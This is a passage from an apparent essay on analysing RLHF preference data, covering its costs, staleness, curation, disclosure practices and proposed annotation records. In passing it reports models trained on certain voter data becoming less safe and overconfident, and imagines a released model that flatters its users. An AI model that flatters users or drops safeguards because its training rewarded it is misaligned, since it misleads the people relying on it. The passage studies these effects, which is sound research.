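Developers can test such a warning by changing the labels and training again. The experiment with LMArena's votes against refusals, described in the previous section, did this for a reward model. There is less evidence about policies. Movva and colleagues link two of their findings to earlier studies of trained models. Training on HH-RLHF had made models more overconfident, which fits its annotators' dislike of uncertainty, and training on LMArena data had made models less safe, which fits its voters' dislike of refusals.

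These matches support the claim that patterns in the data affect behavior, but Movva and colleagues found the patterns after others had reported the effects. Predicting an effect before training would be stronger evidence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* comes closer to this. Its method identifies concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses, lets people give feedback on them, and then adjusts the data or the rewards. According to the paper, this reduces unintended learning and can strengthen properties that developers want, such as safeguards.

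### The cost of looking

Analyzing existing comparisons costs much less than collecting them. Movva and colleagues' method needs about 9,600 short judgments from a small language model to check its descriptions of one dataset. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000 and takes six weeks to deliver.

The analysis also takes people's time. Movva and colleagues advise treating each description as a starting point and reading the comparisons behind it, as they did with the puzzling penalty for sustainability. They asked three outside machine-learning researchers to review the 47 features that significantly predicted choices in five datasets. The reviewers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. These ratings are encouraging, but they can't establish that developers would make better decisions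 with such a list.

Analysing preference data costs little only when the stored records can answer the question. Finding out whether people would repeat their choices, for example, usually requires more labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that checking everything would be expensive and that nobody yet knows how much checking is needed to noticeably improve the data.

### Comparisons that go out of date

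Another objection is that old comparisons lose their value as the policy changes. Lambert says preference data works best when the responses come from the policy or a closely related model, because models differ in how they write. Teams therefore collect data in rounds and expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. He estimates that millions of dollars' worth of preference data is never used to train a final model.

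The fact that newer models write differently is a better reason to stop training on old comparisons than to stop consulting them. If a model released in June flatters its users, its developers will want to examine the comparisons it was trained on in March, even if the next model writes differently. Old comparisons are much less informative about habits that first appear in later models, because annotators can't have judged a style that no model had yet used.

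Even for training, newer data may not be enough. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* lists three design choices that strongly affect the results of repeated training, and one is whether to pool the comparisons from all rounds or keep them separate. Keeping the earlier rounds takes little storage, since a million comparisons with two 500-word answers each come to roughly 7 gigabytes of text.

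### Whether curation counts as analysis

Developers can reply that they already examine their data closely, because they filter, correct and reuse it. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the most thorough published example, describes a collection of 40 million comparisons gathered from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, which produced about a million comparisons, language models tagged each one with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a good answer should have, and how to judge that pair. Human annotators checked some of these comparisons using search engines and other tools. The developers then looked for comparisons similar to those their reward model got wrong, and had language models relabel them.

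In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining comparisons without human help. The final selection contained 26 million. The developers also reversed the labels on comparisons from the 14 million they had discarded, and added these comparisons to the training data of an experimental model. The model's average score on seven benchmarks was 88.6 with them and 85.8 without them.

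Curation improved the reward models. In a test with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons produced no improvement over the starting model. In another test, human checking raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 when they also had the tags, the tools and the full instructions.

Other developers also use reward models to check preference labels. Cohere used one to relabel its larger dataset for Command A. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several open preference datasets with an independent reward model and found a non-negligible number of pairs in which the rejected response got the higher score. It treats these as possible labeling errors.

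People curate a dataset to clean up wrong labels, but they analyze it to learn what the labels favor. Analysis therefore produces a claim that others can dispute, such as that voters prefer unsafe answers to refusals.

The difference matters most where there is no correct answer. If a program fails to run, an annotator who preferred it probably made a mistake. But suppose 60% of annotators prefer emails in prose and 40% prefer bullet points. A filter that keeps only the comparisons that match a reward model's ranking could remove nearly all the labels from the 40%. Anyone who later studied the remaining labels would conclude that almost everyone prefers prose.

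Curation can also supply material for analysis. For example, someone could use Skywork's tags to check whether curation reversed more labels on controversial questions than on factual ones. The developers used the tags to keep the data varied, find similar comparisons and guide annotators. Such projects refute the claim that developers train on preference data without looking at it, but they don't show that developers know what models learn from it.

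### What developers disclose

The evidence about usual practice is from published documents, so it can't rule out analysis that companies keep private. Chalkidis graded the documents for six families of models on ten questions about alignment, from 0 for no information to 4 for a complete account. His review runs up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama contained detailed information, and later documents for those families contained much less or none. The most recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention how the companies used human preference data, or whether they used any.

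Few of these companies have published the comparisons either. Of the projects Chalkidis reviewed, only Anthropic's early work came with public preference data, the roughly 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and released none. OpenAI had published comparisons from earlier projects on summarization and long answers, but none from the GPT series. According to Lambert, no open model had come with both its full human preference data and its collection methods by 2026. The largest recent datasets he lists are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections.

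Chalkidis attributes the decline partly to commercial secrecy, since companies regard the data as valuable property. He also suggests that developers now focus on reasoning and other new abilities, that they may have little new to report about human feedback, and that they rely more on data generated by models. Lambert adds that the default terms of companies that sell preference data often prohibit buyers from releasing it.

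Privacy is another obstacle. Many of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the team filtered out prompts that contained personal information. Details about annotators could also identify them, especially in a group of only 40.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't prevent developers from studying their own data. A developer could also publish a list of the patterns it found without releasing any comparisons. Outsiders would then have to trust the list, unless an independent reviewer could check it against the data.

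### If human comparisons matter less

The argument may become less important because developers increasingly train on AI feedback, rubrics and answers that a program can check. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this possible, but reply that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

AI-generated labels also need examination, but they are easier to study than human ones because developers can rerun the judge or record how it reached each label. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu (2026) tested a way to record this. A language model fills in a fixed list of attributes for each prompt and response. Written rules turn the attributes into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is preferable. Anyone with the stored attributes can then recompute the label without rerunning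 the model.

Lyu emphasizes that a label can be reproducible but wrong. If the language model fails to notice that a response contains dangerous instructions, the rules produce the same mistaken label every time. Unlike with a bare preference, though, a reader can see which attribute to check.

### Records that would make the data more useful

Better records would answer many of the questions that ordinary triplets leave open. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four additions to preference datasets:

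- repeated items, to see whether people give the same answer later
- items with the same meaning but different wording, to see whether the wording affects the answer
- random presentation order, to detect people who favor whatever comes first
- information about annotators, along with several items on the same topic, to detect different interpretations of the instructions

They note that the most widely used datasets lack repeated items and variations in wording.

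The table estimates the cost of several such practices for a project that plans to collect 10,000 comparisons.

| Practice | What it can show | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show 500 comparisons to the same annotators again, days later | How often people repeat their choices | 5% more labels |
| Store a coded identifier for each annotator | Whether some people consistently differ from others | No extra labels, but a privacy risk |
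| Have one person judge all three pairs among three responses, for 500 sets | Whether choices form more cycles than noise would produce | No extra labels, but 1,500 fewer different responses |
| Ask for a written reason on 1,000 comparisons | What annotators say they noticed | About 17 hours, at a minute each |
| Analyze the responses before collecting labels | Which preferences the data can measure | About 10,000 short judgments by a language model |

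With 500 repeated comparisons, a developer could estimate how often people repeat their choices to within about four percentage points. Developers probably can't avoid collecting these repeats by screening annotators, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent they were.

The additions that Ghafouri and colleagues propose do not include closed triples, which developers need to test transitivity. Closed triples are most informative when combined with repeated comparisons. If the repeats show that people pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, noise alone should produce cycles in about 16% of triples, by the calculation in the section on transitivity. A rate well above 20% across 500 triples would then suggest that noise isn't the only cause. Developers should spread the three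 comparisons over different sessions, because people who remember their earlier answers may try to be consistent.

Annotator identifiers help even developers who would rather improve the statistical model than study the data, because fitting a Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each annotator requires linking each label to its annotator. In response to the suggestion that such a model could absorb inconsistent labels, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it would still treat having no opinion and having an unsettled one as two degrees of the same noise, although they call for different remedies. A random code for each annotator is enough to fit the model, so the developer can store names and personal details elsewhere or not at all.

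Annotators' written reasons should be interpreted cautiously, because Movva and colleagues warn that they are often brief and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately. Reasons can still help to distinguish between motives that a label leaves unclear, such as whether an annotator rejected an answer about sustainability because of the topic or because it ignored the question.

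Developers can also improve the next round of data by analyzing earlier comparisons before labeling begins. If annotators tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability because it was usually irrelevant, developers can add prompts that ask about it and pairs of responses that differ in how well they address it. They can then check whether annotators still reject the responses that mention it.

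Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset also report how much better a reward model performs when trained on all of the data than on 10% to 25% of it, and how well it performs when some labels are reversed. Lambert and colleagues suggest Reward Reports, which developers would use to check over time whether changes in a model match the instructions they gave annotators. Developers who correct labels can make both reports more informative by storing the original label beside the new one, with a note of who or what changed it.
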